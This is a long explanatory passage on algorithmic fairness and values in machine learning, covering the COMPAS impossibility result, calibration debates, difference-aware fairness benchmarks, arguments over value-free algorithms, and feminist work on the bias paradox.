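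A model that uses scores to judge ability might be built on the assumption that "what you see is what you get", meaning that scores closely reflect real ability. Or it might be built on the assumption that "we're all equal", meaning that ability is spread in much the same way in every group, so any gap between groups' scores must come from something else.

Suppose that group A averages 60 on an entrance test and group B averages 50. Ann, from group A, scores 62, and Ben, from group B, scores 57. If the scores measure ability accurately, Ann is the stronger candidate. If the groups are equally able and the ten-point gap comes from the test, the college should compare each applicant with their own group. Ben is then stronger, because he is seven points above his group's average and Ann is only two above hers. Friedler and colleagues show that a method suited to one assumption is unfair under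 the other. Treating similar scores alike discriminates against a group whose scores the test distorts, while equalising the groups' results is unfair to individuals if the scores were accurate.

Evidence can sometimes help with the choice. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college entrance test, work differently for African American students. In the hospital study, researchers could check spending against records of illness. Pot, Kieusseyan and Prainsack (2021) argue in *Not all biases are bad* that deliberately biasing a medical dataset, so that it departs from the world as it is, can make the resulting decisions more equitable. For example, a developer might include extra scans from groups whose cancers radiologists have tended to miss.

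But "we're all equal" can be a factual claim that the groups don't differ in the ability that matters, or a moral claim that they do differ, for reasons outside anyone's control, and that the decision-maker should treat them as if they didn't. Friedler and colleagues count these as a single assumption because the mathematics is the same. The difference is crucial for the accurate lender, though, because minority applicants in that example are, by stipulation, less likely to repay. The factual claim is therefore false, so anyone who calls the lender biased has to rely on the moral claim, and better data would not settle the dispute.

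Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer to suggest that people who disagree about the moral reading may disagree about when in someone's life society should stop equalizing opportunities and start holding them responsible for their own choices and effort. Almost everyone agrees that a primary school shouldn't ration places by past achievement and that a hospital should choose surgeons by their present skill, but a first mortgage falls somewhere in between.

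### The COMPAS dispute

Courts across the United States use a tool called COMPAS, made by a company then named Northpointe, to estimate how likely defendants are to commit another crime. Its estimates are based on a questionnaire that covers topics such as previous arrests, employment and housing, but not race. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) describes both sides of the argument that followed. Among defendants who had no new arrest within two years, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk 1.9 times as often as white ones. Northpointe and several academics replied that a high-risk label meant much the same for both races, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

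Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that what they were asking for can't usually be had together. Her proof uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
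- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool labels high-risk.

They are tied together by the equation

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels p(1 − FNR)N of them high-risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

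Northpointe's standard was an equal PPV, and ProPublica's was equal error rates. Suppose that a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 2,000 people, with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 700 | 280 |
| All high-risk labels | 875 | 350 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 175 | 70 |
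| People who don't reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

The high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone in group A who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get the label as someone in group B who won't.

The developer can remove this gap only by creating another. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 4.4 per cent while keeping the high-risk label right 80 per cent of the time, the tool would have to miss 82.5 per cent of group A's reoffenders. Or the developer could give group B the same error rates as group A. A high-risk label would then be right 80 per cent of the time in group A but only 50 per cent of the time in group B, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to read the label differently for each group.

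In ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white ones reoffended, so a risk label that was equally reliable for both groups was bound to produce unequal error rates. These figures count only the reoffenders whom police caught, and Chouldechova warns that they could mislead if police catch offenders from one group more often. Criminal history did not fully explain the imbalance. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

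### What the theorem proves about neutrality

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for numerical risk scores at about the same time. These theorems apply to any imperfect predictor, including a judge who relies on experience. The usual exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction. Chouldechova's equation allows a third, which her paper doesn't mention. If a high-risk label is never wrong, PPV is 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, and the tool can then miss the same share of reoffenders in each. None of these exceptions is likely in a courtroom.

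The theorem doesn't show that "race neutrality is not attainable", as some scholars have concluded, including the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, who wrote those words in 2019. It would also hold in a perfectly just society, for any two groups with different base rates, such as younger and older drivers when an insurer predicts accidents. The proof doesn't depend on who built the tool or on their social position, so it doesn't directly support Haraway's thesis that all knowledge comes from some position.

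The theorem rules out neutral prediction only if a neutral predictor has to satisfy both standards. If fairness requires only one of them, a predictor that meets it can fail the other and still be fair. But the theorem does show that a developer facing unequal base rates has to choose between the standards, and can't justify the choice just by saying that the tool should be fair.

### Are all the criteria required?

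In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) rejects that further premise. He considers eleven statistical criteria that researchers have proposed and argues that at most one, calibration, is necessary for fairness. Calibration requires that a given risk score match the actual rate of the outcome in every group. If a tool gives people a score of 0.8 for reoffending, about 80 per cent of them in each racial group should turn out to reoffend. Hedden accepts that violating the other criteria may be a warning sign of unfairness, but he denies that it makes a prediction unfair.

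His argument uses coins. Each person gets a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then goes into one of two rooms, which stand for social groups. In a simplified version, the first room holds 50 people whose coins land heads 90 per cent of the time and 50 whose coins do so 10 per cent of the time. In the second room, the figures are 60 and 40 per cent. A predictor reads the label on each coin and predicts heads if the chance is above half. About 50 people in each room will flip tails. In the first room, the predictor will wrongly predict heads for about five of them, a false positive rate of 10 per cent. In the second, it will do so for about 20, a rate of 40 per cent.

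The base rates are equal, no further information could improve the predictions, and the predictor judges each person only by their own coin, so it is hard to say who has a complaint. Yet according to *People are not coins* (2022), the predictor in Hedden's full version violates all eleven criteria except calibration.

The obvious reply, as in that paper's title, is that people are not coins. A defendant's risk may well be the result of mistreatment, unlike a coin's odds. The coin example does show that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, but it doesn't show that it is fair to act on odds that injustice created. Hedden says that his argument is mainly about predictions, not the decisions people base on them.

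In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, the philosopher Lily Hu (2024) disputes a common defence of calibration, that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. She objects that everyone belongs to many groups at once. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with a certain score reoffend, among Black and white defendants alike, but that the figure is 65 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women. The score is calibrated by race, but a judge who reads it as a 60 per cent risk will overestimate the danger from women of both races. Chouldechova cites early findings that a risk tool used in the federal courts was calibrated by race but not by sex. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every possible group, so someone has to decide which groups to calibrate for.

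### Changing the decision instead of the prediction

Green thinks the search for the right fairness criterion overlooks the discrimination that comes before a prediction. He imagines a risk tool that never makes a mistake. It would meet both ProPublica's and Northpointe's criteria, but it would also label a larger share of Black defendants high-risk, because discrimination has left more of them in conditions that lead to crime. Courts would then jail more of them before trial, so the tool would perpetuate the earlier injustice.

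In Green's view, the theorem matters so much only because the groups differ in risk and courts punish people for being high-risk. Governments can change both. Better access to education, welfare and housing reduces crime, and so could narrow the gap in base rates. Courts can also make a high-risk rating less harmful. Green reports that several places stopped seeking detention for minor and non-violent charges and saw no increase in reoffending. Others respond to high risk with practical support, so a false positive means that someone gets help they didn't need.

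Lowering the stakes also addresses a complaint that equal error rates would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* divides complaints about algorithms into comparative and non-comparative ones. A defendant may object that the court treats other people better, which is a comparative complaint. She may also object to being jailed for a crime she hasn't committed, and that objection holds even if the court makes the same mistake equally often with everyone.

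"Escaping" in Green's title is a little strong. His reforms change how much people lose because of the arithmetic, but the arithmetic itself stays the same as long as base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Most of the reforms are also outside a developer's control, and a court that has to decide tomorrow whether to release someone can't wait for schools to improve.

### "If this person were of another race"

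Swapping the name on a résumé, or the entry for race, is a way to test whether the decision about an individual applicant would have been different if that person had been of another race. This test does not rely on group statistics.

The accurate lender passes this test because its algorithm works from income, assets, education and credit history, so changing only the applicant's ethnicity doesn't change the decision. But if the same person had grown up in the majority group, she would probably have gone to a different school and had a different job and more savings, and the bank might have approved her application. The result depends on what the tester holds fixed. Friedler and colleagues point out that a tester who changes only the group label accepts the rest of the data as the right basis for the decision, which is the "what you see is what you get" assumption again.

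The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann made a deeper objection in 2019 and developed it the next year in a paper with Hu about sex in machine learning. The test treats race or sex as a separate trait that could be switched while the rest of the person stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu think this gets social categories wrong, because much of what the test treats as an effect of race, such as where people live and what others expect of them, is part of what it is to belong to a race in a society like the United States. Removing all of that would leave something like skin colour, without the meaning that made people discriminate. If they are right, no experiment can isolate the effect of race, and calling a decision discriminatory always involves a view about how people in a given social category ought to be treated.

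The objection is weaker against narrower questions. The question of whether an employer would call back the same résumé with a different name on it has a clear answer, which Bertrand and Mullainathan found by experiment. But their experiment wasn't designed to show how real applicants got their qualifications, so a model could pass every test of this kind and still do what the accurate lender does.

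### When a chatbot should distinguish between groups

Lenders and courts make decisions about particular people, but a chatbot also describes the world, and treating all groups alike can make its descriptions false. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers who were Black or Asian. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. A developer can choose whether pictures of doctors should match the workforce or show more variety. A request for a German soldier in 1943 is mostly a question about history, but Google had applied the same policy to both kinds of request.

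*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) traces such failures to the way researchers measure fairness. Of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models, 32 rewarded models for treating every group the same. The paper proposes sorting tests into three kinds. Descriptive tests have a factual answer, such as which groups are over-represented in an occupation. Normative tests concern what should happen, such as who should get a loan. Correlation tests don't specify which of these they measure. For example, a model may have to complete the sentence "The woman worked as" without being told whether to reflect the present workforce or a fairer one, so no score can show that it did well. More than half of the earlier tests were correlation tests.

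Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half descriptive and half normative. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups. For instance, a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews and turn away Presbyterians. In the other half, the right answer treats the groups alike. The "difference awareness" score is the share of real differences that the model identifies. The "contextual awareness" score is the share of the differences it identifies that are real. Suppose a model correctly identifies 700 of 1,000 real differences, but also wrongly picks out one group in 350 of the 1,000 questions where it should treat both alike. It scores 0.70 for difference awareness and 700/(700 + 350), or 0.67, for contextual awareness.

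The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9B were close to perfect on two popular fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones, where guessing would give 0.33. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Prompts that told the model to avoid bias nearly always made difference awareness worse, even on questions of fact. After such a prompt, a model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

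The factual half of this evidence is more persuasive, because the "right" answers to the normative questions depend on the researchers' values. One set of these questions is about whether there should be greater efforts to recruit Black Americans into particular jobs, and another is about who should avoid wearing a Lakota war bonnet to a costume party. Someone who opposes affirmative action could lose marks for a considered answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and advise users to pick the tests whose values they share and not to average the results.

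The opposite kind of prompt, which encouraged models to notice differences between groups, improved their difference awareness. But it worsened their contextual awareness, because they also drew distinctions where none existed.

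## Would a model trained on faultless data be neutral?

Suppose a lender had complete and accurate records of every loan it had ever made, in a society that had never treated anyone unfairly. A model trained on those records would still have to use past borrowers to make predictions about new ones, and the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson thinks it can't do so without relying on somebody's values.

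In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson (2024) argues that even a superhuman engineer, immune to self-interest and commercial pressure, could not build a value-free algorithm for real decisions. She reasons that data never settle which general rule is right, so every learner needs further assumptions, and that nobody can choose those assumptions without drawing on social values. Hardly anyone disputes that learners need assumptions, but people disagree about whether choosing them must involve social values.

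### Two rules that fit the same records

Suppose the lender has four past borrowers:

| Borrower | Years in current job | Owns a home | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Carl | 2 | No | No |
| Dina | 1 | No | No |

One possible rule is to lend to people who have spent at least five years in their job, and another is to lend to homeowners. Both rules give the right answer for all four borrowers. Then Eva applies. She has been in her job for seven years and rents her flat, so the job rule accepts her and the home rule rejects her. Nothing in the records favours either rule. The choice affects other applicants too, because the home rule is hard on anyone whose parents couldn't help with a deposit, and the job rule is hard on anyone who has just come back to work after raising children.

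Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits more than one general conclusion. The lender could make a few loans to renters with steady jobs and see which rule does better, but other rules would still fit the evidence. If it records ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible kinds of applicant. If it has seen 1,000 of these kinds, each of the other 24 might or might not repay, so 2²⁴ rules, nearly 17 million, fit every record.

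Johnson traces the difficulty to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Predictions from past cases are reliable only if the future resembles the past, and all the evidence for that assumption also comes from the past. Even someone who accepts the assumption has to decide which resemblances count, since Eva resembles Ana in her job but Carl in her housing.

A learner therefore needs some preference among the rules that fit the data, such as a preference for simple ones. Computer scientists call this preference an inductive bias. It doesn't come from the data, and the term doesn't imply error or unfairness.

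### The no-free-lunch theorem

Writers on machine learning often support this point with the "no-free-lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use oatmeal as an example. On each of three mornings, someone guesses whether their oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are eight possible sequences of good and bad bowls. Any method of guessing will be right on all three mornings in one sequence, on two mornings in three sequences, on one morning in three sequences, and on no mornings in one sequence. Averaged over all eight sequences, every method is right half the time.

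If all possible worlds count equally, no learning method predicts unseen cases better on average than any other. A method that always expects the opposite of what happened before does as well as a sensible one, and neither does better than a coin toss.

It doesn't follow that all methods are equally good in the real world. Counting all the sequences equally means assuming that each bowl is like a coin toss, independent of the earlier ones, in which case nobody could learn from the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept only the weaker conclusion that no method can succeed in every possible world from data alone.

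*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that real problems have a lot of structure in common, and that neural networks are well suited to it. The paper measures structure by the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce the data. Almost all possible datasets are too random for any short program to reproduce, but such datasets are very rare in practice. The theorem proves that a learner needs assumptions, but they don't have to be about gender or any other social matter.

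### Johnson's case against purely technical choices

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five qualities of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Philosophers call these epistemic values because they are supposed to lead towards the truth. Defenders of the "value-free ideal" accept that moral and political values influence what scientists study, but want only epistemic values to determine what scientists conclude.

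Johnson denies that anyone can draw this line, and bases her case on work from the 1990s by the philosopher Helen Longino. Longino contrasted Kuhn's list with a feminist one that included novelty and usefulness for human needs. The lists conflict because Kuhn wanted new theories to be consistent with accepted ones, while someone who values novelty wants them to differ. If the accepted theories helped to keep women down, insisting on consistency helps to preserve that situation, and asking for novelty is a way to challenge it.

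One of the two arguments Johnson finds in Longino, the "justification argument," is about why someone picks one list over the other. An engineer may choose a simple model over a flexible one and call the choice technical. But to explain why simplicity matters here, the engineer will eventually have to mention what the system is for and whom it serves, which are social considerations.

The "constitutive argument" goes further, and Johnson finds it the more persuasive of the two. According to this argument, even an engineer who considers only simplicity will absorb the values of the surrounding society, because what seems simple depends on what that society treats as standard.

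Johnson's example is the sleeping drug zolpidem, sold as Ambien. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1992 with the same dose for men and women. In her account, researchers had assumed one kind of body for simplicity, and in a society that privileges men, that body was male. Women took nearly twice as much as they should have, and many were still unfit to drive the next morning. The FDA halved the recommended dose for women in 2013.

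*Making a 'sex-difference fact'* (Zhao, DiMarco and colleagues, 2023) describes a more complicated history. Early researchers did look for sex differences, and a 1995 analysis found none. The 2013 decision grew out of a dispute over Intermezzo, a version of zolpidem for people who wake in the middle of the night. A study of 20 men and 20 women found no clinically significant impairment in a driving test four hours after a dose, although one woman, the lightest participant, fell asleep at the wheel. The FDA was still worried about how much of the drug remained in patients' blood. The manufacturer won approval by proposing a half dose for women, without running new trials. The FDA later extended the half dose to other forms of zolpidem and told doctors to consider it for men as well.

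Researchers also disagree about the biology. Zhao and colleagues report that the sex difference in how fast people clear the drug is usually no longer statistically significant after adjustment for body weight. *Zolpidem and Gender* (2019) reports that women clear it 35 per cent more slowly on average and that weight does not explain the gap. But it finds no evidence of a particular risk to women, and warns that the lower dose could leave their insomnia untreated.

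Even if Johnson's version were correct, the example would not quite prove her point. If women needed less of the drug, the single dose was inaccurate, and researchers who cared only about accuracy had a good reason to change it. Simpler dosing rules also don't always favour men. Giving one dose to all men and another to all women is still a simplification, and it could disadvantage elderly men, who cleared the drug most slowly in one study.

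An invented example supports her better. Suppose that 900 patients need 20 mg of a drug and 100 need 30 mg, and that the data record this perfectly. A simple model recommends a single dose for everyone. Training adjusts the model to minimise its "loss", a formula for how bad its errors are, and the engineer has to choose the formula:

| What training minimises | Recommended dose | Error for the 900 | Error for the 100 |
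|---|---|---|---|
| The average error | 20 mg | 0 mg | 10 mg |
| The average squared error | 21 mg | 1 mg | 9 mg |
| The largest error | 25 mg | 5 mg | 5 mg |

The data can't show which formula is right, because the formulas differ in whose errors matter and how much. The choice matters here because a simple model can't be right about everyone. If the model could tell the two groups apart and give each patient the right dose, the disagreement would disappear. Johnson also uses the loss function as an example, since engineers want it to reflect how bad a wrong prediction really is, and that depends on what people care about.

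### How sure is sure enough?

Johnson's other main argument comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner, who pointed out in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain. How sure a scientist should be before accepting it therefore depends on how serious a mistake would be. Philosophers now call the chance of a serious mistake inductive risk. Johnson gives the example of software that recognises human shapes. Accuracy of 75 per cent is a nuisance but tolerable if the software switches on office lights, whereas software that controls a self-driving car's brakes has to be nearly perfect.

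For a yes-or-no decision, simple arithmetic connects the costs to the required certainty. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has a disease, C_FN the cost of missing a case and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. Treating the patient has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and not treating has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Treatment is the better choice when *p* is above

t = C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

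If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for treatment is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If a false alarm is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8. Two doctors could therefore agree that a patient has a 50 per cent chance of being ill and still disagree about treatment, without either having misread the evidence. Research can establish how often the disease kills and how often the treatment causes harm, but not how many needless operations are worth one life saved.

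The same formula reveals value judgements in cut-offs that look purely technical. The language filter for C4, the web dataset, kept only pages that its detector rated at least 99 per cent likely to be English. Assuming those probabilities were accurate, that cut-off makes sense only if admitting one foreign-language page is 99 times as bad as losing one English page. The filter applied this ratio to every page, though C4's makers may never have considered it.

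One way to keep values out would be to have the model report probabilities and leave the decisions to people. Officially, COMPAS works this way, giving a score and leaving the decision to the judge. Rudner anticipated this proposal and argued that someone who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that 0.3 is the right figure, which could also be wrong. Defenders of the value-free ideal reply that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis. Johnson concedes that a computer might come closer than a human scientist to simply updating probabilities, and leaves the matter open. Philosophers still disagree about whether scientists can meet the ideal. *Criticizing the methodological vindication of the Value-Free Ideal* (Seidl, 2026) responds to a 2024 defence that draws on the methods of the UN's climate panel.

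Even if reporting probabilities did keep values out, most systems would still have to act on them. A car has to brake or not, and a guardrail has to block an answer or let it through. Johnson also cites evidence that risk scores sway judges, even where the decision is officially the judge's. Inductive risk is the most secure part of her case because it doesn't depend on what happened with Ambien or on any particular list of virtues. But it applies more directly to how people use a model's predictions than to how the model learned to make them.

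### Sterkenburg's reply

In *Values in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) focuses on the learning itself and argues that Johnson moves too quickly from the need for assumptions to the need for social values. His position has softened since a 2024 version, in whose abstract he concluded that a general argument from underdetermination does not show algorithms to be value-laden. In the version he revised in December 2025, he agrees that value judgements always enter in practice, but maintains that engineers also have real epistemic reasons for their designs.

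Sterkenburg asks what reasons people have for designing an algorithm in a particular way. Saying that values helped cause the algorithm would be trivial, since somebody must have wanted to build it. He divides a learning algorithm into a general rule for learning and a set of assumptions about the subject.

Assumptions about the subject can be plain factual beliefs. A chemist who sees one sample of a salt form crystals of a certain shape may conclude that all samples will too. One sample is little evidence, but the chemist also believes that every crystalline substance has a characteristic form. That belief may be false, but it isn't a social value. Similarly, the lender might choose the job rule because other research had shown that steady work predicts repayment.

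Johnson could ask what justifies the chemist's belief, and then what justifies that justification. She suggests that people have to stop somewhere, and that stopping is a practical decision that rests on values. Sterkenburg replies that values don't solve Hume's problem either. If no fact can ultimately justify predictions from past cases, neither can a commitment to equality. He makes a related point against the philosopher Ravit Dotan, who argued in 2021 that the no-free-lunch theorems leave a gap for social values to fill. Sterkenburg says people can fill it with local knowledge, which they choose because they expect it to make predictions more accurate.

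General learning rules can have a mathematical justification. A common one is "empirical risk minimisation". The engineer specifies a set of candidate rules, H, and the algorithm picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. In a standard version of the guarantee, the chosen rule's error rate on new cases is higher than that of the best candidate by at most

2√(ln(2|H|/δ)/(2n))

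where |H| is the number of candidates, n is the number of training examples and δ is a small probability that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 loans, 1,000 candidate rules and δ = 0.05, the chosen rule is at most 4.6 percentage points worse than the best one. If the engineer allows every possible rule based on ten yes-or-no facts, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates and the limit rises to about 38 points, which guarantees very little.

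So an engineer can prefer a small set of rules for a reason unrelated to who holds power. But the guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and even then the best rule in a small set may be poor. Modern neural networks often predict well despite being far too flexible for the classical version of this reasoning to apply, and researchers don't yet fully understand why.

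Sterkenburg's most concrete example is a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits, using postcodes from mail that passed through Buffalo, New York. They designed it assuming that a detector for some feature, such as a short stroke, is useful anywhere in the image, and that a digit stays the same if it moves slightly. Both assumptions are facts about handwriting. Other choices had less to do with evidence. The researchers measured errors by their squares because the training method can't work with a simple count of mistakes, and they had to choose a range for the random starting weights.

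Sterkenburg doesn't say whether convenience of this kind counts as a value in Johnson's sense. He concedes that engineers can't cleanly separate the design of an algorithm from decisions about its purpose, and he leaves aside inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest argument against the ideal. These concessions leave little hope of a value-free system in practice. But he changes where a critic should look. If values enter through the error formula or the cut-off, a critic can identify the decision and propose another, whereas no engineer could do anything about values that entered through the nature of inference itself.

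### Which values are acceptable?

Once people accept that values always enter, saying that an engineer let values influence a model is a weak criticism. Holman and Wilholt (2022), in *The new demarcation problem*, argue that philosophers should now work out how to tell legitimate influences from illegitimate ones. Streppel (2024), in *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, sorts the possible answers for machine learning. Some people endorse or reject particular values, such as fairness. Engineers more often judge by consequences, usually the model's performance. Others ask what role a value plays, whether a choice meets expected standards, or, roughly as Longino does, whether the whole research system is well organised.

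The philosopher Heather Douglas has proposed a test for the role of values, under which they may help decide how much evidence is enough but must not replace evidence. A hospital may scan patients at a 20 per cent risk of cancer because it thinks missing a cancer is worse than an unnecessary scan. It must not report a 10 per cent risk as 30 per cent so that more patients get scanned. The test rules out wishful thinking but little else. It would allow a hospital to scan rich patients at a 20 per cent risk and poor patients only at 60 per cent, even though doing so would be terrible.

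Streppel suggests judging such tests by whether they lead to "contextual adequacy", meaning that people can achieve a given purpose with the model in the setting where they use it. A diagnostic system may be accurate on every dataset and still fail because doctors trust it too much. Streppel also discusses a proposal to rate job applicants by the sentiment of their résumés. The tool may be a bad way to find programmers even if it detects sentiment perfectly. It marks "I am a highly motivated individual" as positive, but a plain statement of interest in a software job as only neutral.

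Adequacy for a purpose can't be the whole answer either, because a model can serve a bad purpose very well. Streppel agrees that people may reject a purpose, but they need some other standard to do so. Streppel also prefers Green's reforms to purely statistical fairness, partly because their purpose is social justice, but that reason won't persuade anyone who disagrees with Green about what justice requires.

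There may be no single test for separating good values from bad ones. De Melo-Martín (2024) distinguishes several worries about values in science, including that they distort findings, that scientists impose their own on everyone else, and that the public stops trusting science. She argues that at least one of these, the worry about trust, doesn't require a dividing line between good and bad values. This seems right for machine learning too. The hospital that inflates its risk figures and the one that neglects poor patients are doing different things wrong, and one test is unlikely to catch both.

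### Do values in a model have to reproduce inequality?

Johnson claims not only that values are always involved, but also that in a world shaped by oppression, people who follow epistemic values will in effect follow oppressive ones. Her best evidence is what happens when people assume that the future will resemble the past. In the imaginary just society, the lender could rely on this assumption without harming anyone. In a real society, even faultless records contain the results of past injustice, and the assumption turns those results into predictions. A developer who drops the patterns that injustice produced will predict the present less accurately. Ratti (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, thinks the assumption also needs ethical scrutiny because it erodes human agency.

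But many other assumptions have no such effect. Nobody is worse off because a network treats a stroke the same way in every corner of an image. A treatment threshold of 0.2 rests on a value judgement, but it might mostly benefit patients whose illness doctors tend to overlook. In the dosing example, choosing any of the three error formulas involves a judgement about whose errors matter, but the formula that minimises the largest error treats the two groups equally.

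To show that a design choice reproduces inequality, a critic has to find out who bears the errors and what a different choice would have done. Obermeyer and colleagues did this for the hospital algorithm by testing other labels. Johnson's argument is a reason to make such comparisons, but their results can't be predicted from it.

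## If every view is partial, how can any dataset be called biased?

People who say that no data are neutral usually go on to criticise particular datasets as biased. The philosopher Louise Antony named the problem with this the "bias paradox" in 1993, and returns to it in *The Importance of Being Partial* (2022). Feminist scholars of the 1980s showed that men's dominance of history, biology and other fields had distorted the results. Some feminist philosophers also attacked the ideal of impartiality itself as unachievable. But if nobody can be impartial, it is hard to say what was wrong with the men's partiality.

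Heikes argues in *The bias paradox* that anyone who gives up on pure neutrality, feminist or not, seems to face the same choice between returning to neutrality and accepting that anything goes.

Suppose three annotators are labeling posts to train a hate-speech detector. In one post, a young Black man greets a friend with a word that is a racial insult when strangers use it. Two of the annotators label the post hateful, so the dataset records it as hateful. The third says the label is biased, because she grew up with the word as a friendly greeting. Her manager answers that everyone's background shapes how they read the post, and that her view is as partial as theirs.

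### Two claims in tension

The paradox causes most trouble for standpoint theory, because its supporters hold both of these claims:

- All knowledge is situated, so it depends on the knower's social circumstances.
- Some social positions, often those of marginalised people, are "less partial and less distorted" than others.

Standpoint theorists claim that all knowledge is situated and that some positions are less distorted than others. Engqvist (2020), in *The Bias Paradox*, shows that these claims conflict only if we add the premise that, if all knowledge is situated, nobody can know that one position is less distorted than another. Standpoint theorists would then be asserting something they can't know. As Engqvist notes, this is not strictly a contradiction, but it would still be a serious problem for them.

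Even if every view is partial in the sense of being incomplete, it doesn't follow that every view is partial in the sense of being slanted, or that all views are slanted to the same degree. A photograph of the front of a house leaves out the back, but it doesn't take sides and nothing in it is false. Some positions are also better than others. Every witness to a car crash sees it from somewhere, but a witness with a clear view is better placed than one behind a parked lorry, and we don't need a view from nowhere to know that.

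The crash is an easy case because everyone agrees on what makes a good view. The annotators may not agree on that, and their dispute mixes questions of fact with a question of judgement. What the man meant and how his friend took it are matters of fact. Whether a platform should treat the word as hateful even between friends, because other people will read it, depends on how to weigh one group's freedom against another's distress. Researchers could show that online pictures misrepresent women's ages by comparing them with a census, but they could not use a census to decide what the platform's rules should be.

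### Antony: judging a bias by its results

Antony uses "bias" for any tendency to lean one way. A bent coin is biased in this sense, but magicians use such coins harmlessly. Using one is wrong only when someone bets with it against people who think it is fair. Minds need biases because evidence always fits more than one conclusion. Children, for example, hear too little speech to work out the grammar of their language unless they favour some possible rules over others from the start.

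Scheman (2013) summarises Antony as holding that the methods of science are generally "truth-conducive", meaning that they tend to lead to true beliefs. A good bias does the same, but whether a bias is good depends on where people use it. Antony cites evidence that children who hear that Rosie "is a carrot-eater" are more inclined to expect others like her to eat carrots than children who hear that she eats carrots whenever she can. Assuming that a named group shares a hidden nature is a quick way to learn about ducks, but a bad way to learn about Muslims from news reports of a terrorist attack.

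The two annotators may be relying on a similar shortcut, treating the word as a sign of hostility. This is probably reliable for messages between strangers but not between friends. On Antony's approach, a researcher would ask the senders and recipients of a sample of posts what the word meant to them, and keep the shortcut only where it is reliable.

Testing for truth helps less when the data accurately record an injustice. Antony thinks most women probably do value family over career. But using this to explain why elite universities have so few women scientists hides the conditions that force women, and not men, to choose between them. It also implies that women have this preference by nature. A dataset full of such sentences could pass every fact-check. To object to it, Antony needs a view about justice as well as a test for truth, and she does say that the fault lies with the unjust society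 that made the claims true.

### Harding: examining the researcher too

Sandra Harding calls for "strong objectivity", in which researchers examine their own position as well as their evidence, and start from the lives of people whom the social order disadvantages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* illustrates the idea with a building that has steps at the front. Someone who can walk sees an entrance, while someone in a wheelchair sees a barrier and is much more likely to ask why there is no ramp.

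Harding doesn't think disadvantage brings insight automatically. She distinguishes a perspective, which people have just by being where they are, from a standpoint, which a group achieves through shared political struggle. Disadvantaged people do have a head start, because they often have to understand the dominant group's world as well as their own. Māori people in New Zealand had to learn English to survive colonisation, but the colonists could manage without learning Māori.

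This avoids the paradox if a person's position leads them to a question and ordinary evidence answers it. Engqvist gives an example, inspired by a real case, in which two scientists want to know why rhesus monkeys mate more often when the females are ovulating. Karl assumes the males initiate mating, and spends months trying to learn how they know the time is right. Josephine is fed up with scientists ignoring females, so she checks whether the females initiate it, and finds that they do. Her position led her to the hypothesis, but the monkeys' behaviour confirmed it, and Karl could have made the same observations.

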